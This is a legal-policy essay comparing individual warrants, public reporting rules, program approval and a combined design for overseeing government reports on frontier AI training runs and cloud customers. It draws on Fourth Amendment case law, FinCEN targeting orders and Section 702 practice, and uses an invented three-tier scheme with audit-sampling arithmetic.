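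The NSA wanted a complete archive so that it could look up a few hundred numbers, and no human saw the vast majority of the records. By contrast, a government collects reports on frontier training runs because it intends to read them, so needing a judge's permission to open each one would defeat much of the purpose. The 2014 model fits better where a scheme gathers files on very many customers and officials need only a few. The plan to identify every foreign cloud customer would be such a scheme if the files went to the government instead of staying with the providers.

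The dispute over relevance applies to any version. A judge can supervise a program like this only if the legislature has clearly authorized it, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the scope of such powers be public. Companies and voters can tell who is covered if the law specifies "every customer whose training run exceeds 10^26 operations." They could not tell from a power to demand records "relevant to national security," even if a court later agreed in secret that it covered the same customers.

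The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for AI developers falls between the two. Commerce published the threshold and invited comments, which the government never did for the phone program. But Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns military supply. A company that refused to report could have argued, as the ACLU did about Section 215, that Congress had never agreed to this use of the law.

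## Reporting duties and inspections that need no individual warrant

American banks report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Treasury Department without a judge's approval. US law probably doesn't require that approval for compute reports either, as long as they contain only usage figures and customers' identities. The government would probably need a warrant to demand a customer's code or training data, or to inspect a data center if the operator refused to let the inspectors in.

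These answers depend on the Fourth Amendment. Both the customer and the cloud provider could challenge a compute report under it, and courts treat their claims separately.

### What customers lose by using a company

The customer's main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, which the FISC used to justify collecting telephone records in bulk. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his canceled checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

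*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set a limit. Police investigating a series of store robberies had ordered a suspect's phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers his phone had used. The Court called this a search for two reasons. Location records reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers, since people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. People also don't really choose to share these records, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard without one.

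The newest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had no suspect in the robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they got a warrant ordering Google to find the phones that had been nearby. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 phones, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service and that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court rejected both arguments. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

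The warrant in that case worked much like program approval. A magistrate approved a place, a time and a three-step procedure, and the police decided whose data to examine more closely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The Court left a lower court to decide whether such a warrant is valid.

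A cloud provider's billing records look more like the bank records in *Miller* than like a map of someone's movements. The provider creates them for its own purposes, and a customer who rents 20,000 chips knows that the provider counts them. But the third-party doctrine is less secure than it was. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for different reasons, asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". Some courts still apply it broadly. William S. Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in a 2025 case that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches.

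### Usage figures and encrypted content

Lu, whose analysis predates *Chatrie*, expects the third-party doctrine to leave usage logs unprotected because providers keep them in the ordinary course of business. Several appeals courts have reached the same conclusion about IP addresses. But a customer who encrypts training data has deliberately hidden it, even from the provider. Courts protect the contents of a locked briefcase, and one court has compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container.

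Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, disagreed with this comparison in a 2001 article. He argued that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from an official who deciphers such a message. In his view, encryption therefore doesn't create a right to keep a message secret. Other scholars reply that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a good encryption key, so a key shuts people out as a lock does. Lu adds that since Kerr's article, the Supreme Court has paid much more attention to how people use technology.

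The dispute over encryption may matter less after *Chatrie*. The majority's comment about documents on Google's servers did not depend on whether they were encrypted. If courts extend it to a company's training data, the government would need a warrant to get that data from the provider, encrypted or not. Kerr's argument would then matter mainly when officials had already lawfully obtained an encrypted copy. But the Court was discussing people's phones, and a business that rents a data center has a weaker claim to privacy.

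Providers might also rely on consent, since customers agree to their terms of service. Courts disagree about this. One held that a Microsoft user had consented to a search of his stored files by accepting the company's terms, while another found that an email provider's right to look at messages didn't eliminate its customers' privacy. Kerr thinks the terms should be irrelevant to consent. Lu found that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none of the companies says in its terms that it will monitor content for law enforcement.

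### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If a provider looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, that isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment. If the government requires it to look, the provider may become a government agent, subject to the same limits as the police.

The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. An appeals court held in 2020 that Google was therefore not a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files. In another case, to avoid being treated as a government agent, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business reasons for scanning.

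Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal would have passed this test, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about without requiring them to scan anything. That may be too optimistic, because the proposal's broad definition of knowledge and its criminal penalties would have given a cautious provider a strong incentive to scan anyway. A court would have to decide whether such a strong incentive amounts to compulsion.

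If a provider's automatic monitoring flags a training run as dangerous and an official opens the customer's files before any employee has looked at them, the official may learn something the provider didn't know, which could count as a new search. In the child-abuse cases, two appeals courts ruled that officials had conducted a new search in this way, and two others ruled that they hadn't. The provider could have an employee check each flagged run first, but investigating more for the government's benefit would make the provider look more like the government's agent.

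Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Lu expects courts to uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as the size of a training run. A duty to judge whether a model could help hackers would be harder to defend, since that judgment is partly opinion. Lu also thinks that forcing providers to write software to break their own encryption would be unconstitutional. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Some scholars reply that code that only performs a function isn't speech.

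### Can the provider object for itself?

The third-party doctrine defeats only the customer's claim. The provider has a privacy interest in its own business records, though the Supreme Court has long given companies less protection than individuals. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court allowed an agency to demand reports from companies without a warrant if the agency had the authority to ask, the demand was reasonably definite, and the information was relevant. It also warned that a demand could be too sweeping.

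*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) applied this approach to the cash reports. The Court upheld the $10,000 rule against the banks' objections, partly because it covered only abnormally large transactions. The Court didn't rule on the privacy claims of the customers who had joined the case, since none of them claimed to have made a transaction that large. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the six-justice majority needed, added that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

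A threshold of 10^26 operations resembles the one in *Shultz* because very few customers reach it. But a fixed threshold covers more people over time. The Treasury Department set the *Shultz* threshold at $10,000 in 1972, when that was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and has never raised it. Computing gets cheaper each year, so a training run that is abnormally large when a law passes may be ordinary ten years later.

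A 2018 New York City law meant to find illegal hotels went much further than the bank rule. It required home-rental websites to report every month on all their short-term rentals in the city, including each host's name, address and contact details. Airbnb and a competitor sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the websites had their own privacy interest in the records, and that collecting data on every host each month without suspicion was probably unreasonable. The city later settled for quarterly reports that left out homes whose owners rarely rented them.

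Engelmayer drew on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that hotels had to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court didn't object to hotels having to keep the registers. It required only that a hotel be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being penalized for refusing it. A compute law could meet this requirement without a judge approving each report, if a company could challenge a demand before being penalized.

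The government has done better defending company-ownership reports. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, tens of millions of companies were supposed to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them. A federal judge in Michigan ruled in March 2025 that this was an unreasonable search. But that December the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the act and found no Fourth Amendment violation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

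That ruling had little practical effect. The Treasury Department had already exempted American companies and owners through an interim rule, which remained in force after the decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update*. A later administration could presumably restore the wider duty.

The ownership law covered far more people than New York's, so the number of reports can't be what makes a duty unconstitutional. One difference is that the ownership law required companies to report a few fixed facts about themselves, while New York's required a continuing supply of data about other people. On that basis, the Commerce Department's proposal for AI developers would be easier to defend than a duty on cloud companies to report on their customers, although the proposal's open-ended questions might be too indefinite under *Morton Salt*.

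### The $200 reports on the southwest border

The Treasury Department has tested how far it could extend the bank rule. Since 1988, it has been able to issue "geographic targeting orders", which can lower the threshold for reporting cash transactions in a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) used one to lower the threshold from $10,000 to $200 for check-cashing and money-transfer shops in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California, to catch Mexican drug cartels laundering money.

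The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) describes the effects on one San Diego shop. Novedades had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the new order covered at least 99 percent of its business. The shop estimated that the reports would take at least 14 hours of extra work a day, and it usually had one person on duty. In the single week the order applied, the shop lost more than half of the customers to whom the owner explained the new rule. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. A similar shop a five-minute drive away was outside the area the order covered.

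Courts in Texas and California both blocked the order, for different reasons. In San Antonio, Judge Fred Biery found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) contrasts the $200 order with the rule in *Shultz*, which applied uniformly nationwide and affected few transactions. The $200 order covered most of the shops' everyday business but exempted banks and payment apps. The government argued that, under *Miller*, customers had no privacy in these records. Biery replied that, under *Carpenter*, courts should not extend *Miller* automatically.

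A second Texas judge adopted his reasoning that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. When the government's appeal reached the Fifth Circuit in November, one judge suggested that the choice of ZIP codes was "random", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025).

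In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that FinCEN's decision was probably a "rule" and not an "order", so FinCEN should have published a proposal and considered the public's comments first. In administrative law, a rule sets policy for a whole class, while an order settles a matter for particular parties. FinCEN had called its decision an order, but it named no businesses, relied on general facts, and covered an area with more than a million people. FinCEN had also ignored what the reports would cost the shops. The court did not decide the constitutional question.

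This closely resembles the distinction between an individual order and program approval. A duty to report every training run above a compute threshold would be a rule by the same test, so an agency would have to invite comments unless Congress said otherwise. That process would make the agency explain the rule in public and let a judge check the explanation afterward, though it wouldn't put a judge in charge of the scheme.

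FinCEN's explanation was poorly supported. The government's main evidence was an internal memo that was dated "March XX" and still contained tracked changes. When the trial judge asked what the date meant and whether FinCEN had ever issued the memo, the government's lawyer didn't know.

FinCEN has kept requiring the reports despite losing in court. The first order expired in September 2025, and FinCEN replaced it with one that had a $1,000 threshold and covered a larger area, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order* (2026). The March 2026 version covered parts of four states and led to another lawsuit, in Arizona. On September 2, FinCEN reissued the order for Texas and New Mexico only. The Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) points out that the new order leaves out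 the two states where the Ninth Circuit's ruling applies. The institute represents Novedades and some of the Texas shops, and was still waiting for the Fifth Circuit's decision.

### A warrant that needs no suspect

A government that receives compute reports will sometimes want to check them in person, such as by counting the chips in a data center. American law has a special kind of warrant for these visits. A judge can issue one after reviewing how officials chose the site, without requiring evidence against the people who use it.

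The idea comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with him that the inspectors needed a warrant if he objected, but it said they could get one without evidence that anything was wrong with his apartment. They had to show that they were following reasonable standards for inspecting an area, based on factors such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building. The Court reasoned that bad wiring can't be seen from the street and that the inspectors weren't looking for evidence of crimes.

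*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this to workplace safety. Bill Barlow, who owned a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, turned away an inspector after learning that nobody had complained about the company and that its name had come up through the agency's selection process. The Court held that the agency needed a warrant, but could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral data, such as the number of workers in each industry.

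Suppose Congress created a similar system for data centers. The agency might plan to inspect every very large AI cluster once every two years, and to pick one in ten of the smaller sites each year by lottery. If the lottery selected a data center in Ohio and the operator refused to let inspectors in, the agency would show a judge the law, the plan and the record of the draw. The judge would check that the site was chosen by the lottery and decide what the inspectors could do there. The judge might let them count chips, read power meters and compare billing logs with the operator's reports, but not open customers' files.

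If the operator had just criticized the government and its site was not in the draw, the judge would probably notice. An inspection warrant therefore limits the government's choice of specific sites, unlike the general finding that the FISC judge rejected in 2007. The government also has to show much less than it would for an individual order, since inspectors need no facts about wrongdoing.

Some justices thought these warrants were nearly worthless. Tom Clark, dissenting in a related case in 1967, predicted that officials would have them "printed up in pads of a thousand or more", with a space for the street number. In the Barlow case, John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that such warrants weakened the meaning of probable cause while giving businesses little extra protection. Their criticism is strongest when a plan covers every site, because the judge then has no selection to check. The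 warrant is most useful when officials can visit only a few sites and could abuse their power to choose which ones.

The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *Patel* it listed only four: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Data centers have no comparable history of regulation, so an agency would probably need a warrant or the operator's consent. Most operators would probably consent. But where customers keep their own servers in locked cages, the operator's consent might not cover those cages.

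### Public rules and unseen reports

People affected by a public rule can challenge it quickly. The Texas shops sued on April 1, 2025, and had a temporary court order protecting them ten days later, before the $200 rule took effect. New York's original law never took effect. By contrast, the telephone-records program ran for seven years before the public learned of it. The judges in the border cases also heard from the shopkeepers about what the reports would do to their businesses. The FISC could not have heard from the people affected while working in secret.

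FinCEN chose to publish the border order, but the law behind it doesn't guarantee this openness. By default, targeting orders are confidential, and a business that receives one may not reveal that it exists. When the Treasury Department wrote its procedures in 1989, it planned to send the orders by registered mail and not to publish them, because criminals who knew about an order would go elsewhere. A government could make the same argument for secrecy about compute reports, since a developer who knew which providers had to report could rent from another.

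Even under a public rule, the customer is in a weak position. Papers, Please! (2026), a civil liberties website, points out that the California courts considered only the rights of the shops, not of the people whose transactions the shops would report. Those people knew about the reports because a clerk had to ask for their Social Security numbers. A cloud provider already holds its customers' details, so it could report the company that simulates the weather without asking it for anything, and the company might not know it had been reported.

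Copying the bank rules that Heim and colleagues use as a model could make this worse. When a bank reports a suspicious transaction, federal law forbids it to tell the customer. If a compute law included the same ban, only the provider could object to a mistaken report, and it would have little reason to, because a few reports a year would cost a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft almost nothing. Novedades sued because the paperwork threatened to put it out of business.

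A public reporting rule also doesn't control what officials later do with the information. FinCEN keeps its cash reports in a searchable database and gives access to local, state, federal and foreign law enforcement. These agencies don't need a judge's approval for each search, whereas the NSA did need it to search telephone records from 2014. Once the government has the records, a person never suspected of anything can therefore have less protection under a public program than under a secret one.

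## One compute-reporting scheme under each model

The following scheme and its numbers are invented. A new government office collects three tiers of reports from AI developers and cloud companies.

| Tier | Whom it covers | Size | What the office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Developers using more than 10^26 operations in one run | 40 runs a year | Usage figures and identity |
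| Large rentals | Customers renting 1,000 or more AI chips at once | 5,000 customers | Usage figures and identity |
| Foreign accounts | Every foreign customer of a cloud provider | 2 million accounts | Identity only |

The top tier resembles the Commerce Department's proposal for AI developers. The bottom tier resembles the department's plan to identify foreign cloud customers, except that the records go to the government instead of staying with the providers. The company that simulates the weather belongs in the middle tier, although a provider's software might also mistakenly report it as a developer. No tier includes content, such as code or training data.

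### A judge for every customer

Suppose a judge has to approve each report separately, spends eight hours on each one, and works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing the reports for the large training runs would then take 40 × 8 = 320 hours, or about 0.2 judge-years. The table also shows the workload at the Utah judges' median of three minutes.

| Tier | Cases | Judge-years at 8 hours each | Judge-years at 3 minutes each |
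|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 40 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Large rentals | 5,000 | 22 | 0.14 |
| Foreign accounts | 2,000,000 | 8,900 | 56 |

One judge could review all the training runs in about two months. The large rentals would occupy 22 judges full time, twice the FISC's eleven. The foreign accounts would need about 800 times as many full-time judges as the FISC has.

Eight hours may be optimistic, even for a technical case. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) quotes de Figueiredo, who expected the Utah judges to spend more time on longer documents but found only an "extremely weak" correlation. A long application about chips and network traffic might therefore get no more attention than a short one.

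The approver doesn't have to be a judge. At IPCO, for example, trained staff received 329,098 requests for communications data in 2024. They aim to answer the most urgent within six hours and the least urgent within six working days. IPCO spent £15.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, including on its judges and inspectors, so each request cost at most about £46. At that rate, reviewing 2 million foreign accounts would cost about £93 million, which is expensive for a register of cloud customers, but a government could afford it.

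The second problem is that most customers give no grounds for suspicion, and more reviewers would not solve it. Suppose the office has specific evidence against 20 of the 5,000 large renters. Judges applying the usual test would approve 20 reports and refuse 4,980, and the office would lose the overview it wanted. The legislature could instead tell judges to approve any report on a customer who rented at least 1,000 chips. Each judge would then spend eight hours confirming the number of chips on a bill. The weather company would gain nothing from this, because it did rent the chips. For the foreign accounts, the judge would confirm only that the customer was foreign.

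### No approval at all

The legislature could also require no approver, as it did for bank reports on large cash transactions. The office would publish the rule, take comments and start collecting reports. Judges would be involved only if somebody sued.

The developers in the top tier could easily do so. They would know about the duty, since it would fall on them, and they can afford lawyers. A foreign student with one small server probably couldn't, and the student's provider might not bother. The public rule therefore works best for the 40 training runs, where the people affected can defend themselves, and worst for the 2 million accounts.

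### Drafting a compute certification

Under program approval, the office would apply once a year to a judge or commissioner for approval of the whole scheme. Its application would play the part of a Section 702 certification and the procedures that come with it. An office that wanted as much freedom as possible might submit this draft:

| Item | The office's first draft |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect national security by monitoring the development and use of advanced AI |
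| Threshold | 10^26 operations, 1,000 chips, any foreign account, or other levels that the office may set |
| Fields | Names, owners, addresses, payment details, login addresses, chip hours, estimated operations, dates, and other relevant information |
| Retention | Ten years |
| Permitted searches | Any search relevant to the purpose |
| Sharing | Any government agency that needs the information for its work |
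| Audit | The office checks a sample of its own searches each year |

A good reviewer would find something to refuse or narrow in every row.

**Purpose.** Almost any search could serve "national security", so the reviewer could require a separate purpose for each tier and ask whether it justifies that tier. The office might want the training-run reports to learn who is building the largest models, the rental reports to catch developers who split a run among several providers to stay below the threshold, and the foreign account records to trace hackers. The case for the foreign account records looks weakest, because investigators need only a few of them after an attack and could request those from the providers. The reviewer could refuse that tier and approve the other two. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner has similarly refused parts of programs and approved the rest.

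**Threshold.** The reviewer should strike out "other levels that the office may set", since those words would let the office rewrite the scheme after approval. The reviewer also needs to know how often providers will report the wrong customer. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 large renters each do one of the large training runs, and the providers' software correctly spots all of them. If the software also mistakes 1 percent of the other renters for developers, about 50 of the 90 reports will be wrong, even though the software was right about 99 percent of customers. The reviewer could require providers to contact a customer before reporting a training run, which would give the weather company a chance to explain.

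**Fields.** The reviewer also has to remove "other relevant information", because it could include code or training data. The reviewer might remove login addresses from the two upper tiers too. These help to trace a hacker, but they reveal little about the size of a training run and can show where a company's staff work. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can't currently verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. Requiring providers to confirm such details would therefore amount to demanding content, even if the fields looked innocent.

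**Retention.** Keeping a report for ten years might make sense if the model it covers is still in use. For a rental that raised no questions, the reviewer could cut the period to one year. The reviewer should also ask for proof that deletion works, given how long MI5 and the FBI kept data by mistake. For example, the office could plant fake records in its system and check that they are deleted on time.

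**Permitted searches.** The reviewer could define a search as any method of picking out a customer, including filters and automatic matching, and require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each search. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that advance approval within the FBI has helped reduce violations in searches for Americans.

In one respect, these limits matter more for compute reports than for intercepted messages. Only 38 percent of the FBI's searches in 2024 returned anything, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). A search for a customer in the compute scheme would always return something, because the compute office would have a file on every customer.

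**Sharing.** Under Section 702, according to ODNI, the FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations, and these targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025. A reviewer could likewise let another agency see a compute report only if it had an open case on that customer. Hiding customers' names in shared reports would help less, because other agencies can ask for them. In 2025, the NSA revealed 24,487 identities of U.S. persons at other agencies' request, nearly twice as many as the year before, an increase ODNI attributes to a single report about foreign hackers. The reviewer might also keep the reports away from officials who buy AI services, since the reports could reveal a bidder's training plans.

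**Audit.** The office shouldn't be the only one to check its work, so the reviewer could require outside auditors with access to a complete log of searches. It could approve the scheme for six months at first, so that the audit results arrive before its next decision. The reviewer would also have to decide how many searches the auditors should check.

With these changes, the application would be much more than a formality. The reviewer would have removed the largest tier, closed two open-ended clauses and limited who could see the rest, but would not have looked at any customer's file.

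### What a sample of 300 searches can find

Suppose officials search the reports 100,000 times a year and auditors check 300 of those searches, chosen at random. If a share p of all searches is improper, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one improper search is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent are improper, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one in 100,000 is improper, the chance is 1 − 0.99999^300, or about 0.3 percent.

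The 1 percent figure is realistic. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that overseers reviewed FBI searches for Americans and found that 98.9 percent followed the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites a rate of 98.5 percent from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. At the corresponding error rates of 1.1 and 1.5 percent, a sample of 300 searches would have a 96 to 99 percent chance of including at least one improper search.

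Smaller samples can reveal common faults. The Inspector General checked 29 wiretap applications after the Carter Page case. A random sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects one application in ten.

An audit can find no violations in its sample even when the office's staff made many improper searches. If they made 1,000 in a year, or 1 percent of all searches, about one audit in 20 would still find none.

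Suppose one official looks up the weather company because his brother works for a competitor. If this is the only improper search of the year, the auditors have a 0.3 percent chance of picking it. If he did the same thing once a year for ten years, they would have about a 3 percent chance of picking at least one of those searches. To have a 95 percent chance of picking a single year's improper search, they would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000 searches.

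They would also have to recognize it as improper. The official could write that he was looking for a split training run, which would be believable if the company had thousands of chips.

Better audits could partly solve the problem. Auditors could check every search for a named customer and sample the rest, much as the Justice Department must review every FBI search for an American. They could look for officials who open files unrelated to their assigned cases. The office could also tell customers when somebody opens their file, at least after any investigation ends, because the weather company might recognize the official's surname when an auditor would not.

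None of this works for searches missing from the log. The FBI's filter would have escaped a sample of any size.

Program review is therefore good at finding mistakes that many people make, such as misunderstanding a rule or using badly designed software, but bad at finding abuse of a single customer. An individual order addresses that risk by requiring the official to swear to facts about the weather company before he opens its file. He could lie, and the judge might believe him, as the Carter Page case showed, but lying to a judge is harder and more dangerous than typing a false reason into a box.

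### Combining the two

A legislature could use program approval for routine reports and individual orders for the most sensitive uses. The reviewer would approve the collection of reports, and officials could read them for the approved purposes. They would need a judge's order to obtain content or to search for a named customer for any other purpose.

The idea has precedents in the court-approved search terms for American telephone records and in Britain's examination warrants. Under this approach, collecting information and later using it are separate intrusions, and each needs its own justification. The appeals court in the Hasbajrami case took the same view.

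The weather company's case shows how the combination would work:

1. A provider mistakes the company's simulation for a large training run and reports it. An official reads the report, which the approved purpose allows, and asks the provider to check. The company explains what it was doing and the office deletes the report. No judge is involved.
2. Tax investigators learn that the office has a file on the company and ask to see it. Tax is not an approved purpose, so they need an order. They have no facts to suggest wrongdoing, and the judge refuses.
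3. A year later, a bank discovers that a firm under sanctions has been paying the company's cloud bills. Sanctions enforcement isn't an approved purpose either, but the investigators now have a specific fact. The judge lets them see the company's usage and ownership records.
4. The records suggest that the company has stopped simulating the weather and is training a model to attack computer networks. The investigators ask for its code and training data. For these, the judge requires probable cause and a description of the files.

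If the company has encrypted its files and kept the keys, the investigators would have to serve the order on the company itself, which could challenge it. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, "confidential computing" could let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the underlying data. Before letting officials read any of the company's data, a judge could then order it to prove what kind of data it had used.

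The judges' workload would be small. Suppose officials applied for 300 named searches and 20 content orders a year. At eight hours each, these would take 2,560 hours, and the yearly program review would add 200. The total of 2,760 hours is about 1.5 judge-years, compared with more than 8,900 judge-years for approving every report separately. If officials applied for 5,000 named searches instead, the total would be more than 22 judge-years. So many searches might mean that the approved purposes were too narrow, or that other agencies had begun to use the reports as a general directory of companies.

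The design's main weakness is that an official decides whether a search falls within the approved purpose. The official with a brother at the competitor would claim that his search did, and no judge would see his request. The auditors would therefore need to check every named search that officials made without an order, though they would catch careless excuses more reliably than clever ones. If there were 5,000 such searches a year and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 1,250 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

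Nationality is another difficulty, because the privacy rules for Section 702 searches mainly protect U.S. persons. Copying them would leave out everyone in the foreign-account tier. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would restrict warrantless searches of Section 702 messages, would extend protection to people located in the United States, such as a foreign student in Ohio, but not to a cloud customer in Dubai.

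A compute law should require an order regardless of the customer's nationality. Legislators might see little reason to protect people who can't vote for them, but cloud companies would have a commercial reason to ask for this requirement, because their foreign customers can rent computers elsewhere.

### Delay, cost and other objections

An investigator following a hacker may have only hours before the hacker moves to another server, so waiting for a judge could make the search useless. The usual solution is an emergency procedure. In Britain, officials can use some powers immediately and have a Judicial Commissioner review the decision afterward. A Commissioner who disagrees can stop the activity and order officials to destroy what it produced. In 2024, 565 of 3,028 targeted hacking warrants were urgent, as were 264 of 3,058 targeted interception warrants.

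Emergency procedures are easy to misuse. IPCO found that some public authorities were misusing the urgent category for communications data requests. Urgent requests more than doubled as a share of the total between 2019 and April 2024, when they reached 25 percent. The share fell to 18 percent by November, after IPCO raised the problem with the authorities. A compute law should require the office to report how often it uses the emergency route. Most training runs would not involve an emergency, because a run can last for months.

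Caution causes a subtler kind of delay. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worried that the new rules had made FBI agents reluctant to carry out proper searches. This is hard to test, because nobody can count the useful searches that agents decided not to make. The combined design reduces the risk by leaving officials free to read reports for the approved purposes, but an official who is unsure whether a search needs an order may still drop the matter.

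Cost is a weaker objection to the combined design than to individual approval of every report. The greater danger is that a government sets up the oversight and then underfunds it. IPCO's funding for 2025–26 was about 4 percent lower than the year before, although it expected communications data requests to rise by 8 or 9 percent. It warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections, or slower decisions. A compute law could prevent underfunding by tying the reviewer's budget to the number of reports, or by funding the reviewer through fees on the companies that do the largest training runs.

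AI could also help by reading files that no judge has time to read. IPCO began exploring AI tools for its own work in late 2024, but says it will keep a person involved and won't hand its decisions to software. That seems right for approvals, but a model could still help auditors spot odd search patterns. Its mistakes there would matter less because a person would check what it found.

Companies fear that the office will leak their training plans, and the public fears that a court will stretch the law in private. But a compute threshold, unlike a list of surveillance targets, still works when everybody knows about it, so the office could publish the whole certification, the number of customers in each tier, and the reviewer's reasons, and keep only the reports and individual orders secret. Publishing the threshold would make it easier to avoid by splitting a training run, which is one reason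 to collect the rental reports.

A scheme's purposes could widen even if its certification were public. Section 702 has recently gained two uses, fighting the drug trade and vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States. According to ODNI, the FISC had both the government and outside lawyers address whether the NSA's revised rules for travel vetting satisfied the law, and how new restrictions affected messages collected under older certifications. The FBI's revised rules settled one part of the second question by banning searches solely for evidence of a crime, whichever certification the messages were collected under.

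A compute certification should establish from the start how later changes affect records already collected. It could apply new restrictions to every record the office holds, but apply a new purpose only to records collected after that purpose is approved. Otherwise, officials could use companies' reports for purposes that hadn't been approved when the companies filed them. The reviewer could enforce this rule against the office, but not against the legislature, which could change the law at any time.

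Finally, a retired judge who knows a great deal about proportionality may know nothing about chips, and could miss a bad estimate of a training run's size or accept an error rate that came from a laboratory instead of a working data center. IPCO has a Technology Advisory Panel for this kind of problem. In 2024 it had six members, with backgrounds in universities, government and industry. They advise the Judicial Commissioners and have joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and several police organizations.

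A compute reviewer could copy that arrangement, but independent advisers might be hard to find because many of the people who understand frontier training runs work for the companies that carry them out. The panel would need strict conflict-of-interest rules and probably enough money to hire people away from the industry.

### The models compared

The table applies the four tests for an approval to the invented scheme, and adds the workload for judges.

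| Test | Individual orders | Public rule without approval | Program approval | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the approver see? | The government's facts about one customer | There is no approver, though the public can read the rule | Purposes, thresholds, fields, error rates and past violations | The whole program, and the facts about a customer when officials want an order |
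| What can it refuse? | One report | Nothing in advance, though a court can block the rule if somebody sues | A tier, a field, a use or the whole scheme | Any part of the program, and any single request for an order |
| What does it learn afterwards? | Usually little, unless officials ask for a renewal | Only what comes out in a lawsuit | Faults common enough to appear in an audit | Audit results, including checks on every named search made without an order |
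| What protects the weather company? | A refusal if the law requires suspicion, but almost nothing if renting the chips is enough | A lawsuit, if the company learns of the report | Limits on use, and a correction if somebody notices the mistake | The same limits, plus a judge between its file and officials with other purposes |
| Judge-years needed each year | About 8,900 | None, apart from lawsuits | About 0.1 | About 1.5 |
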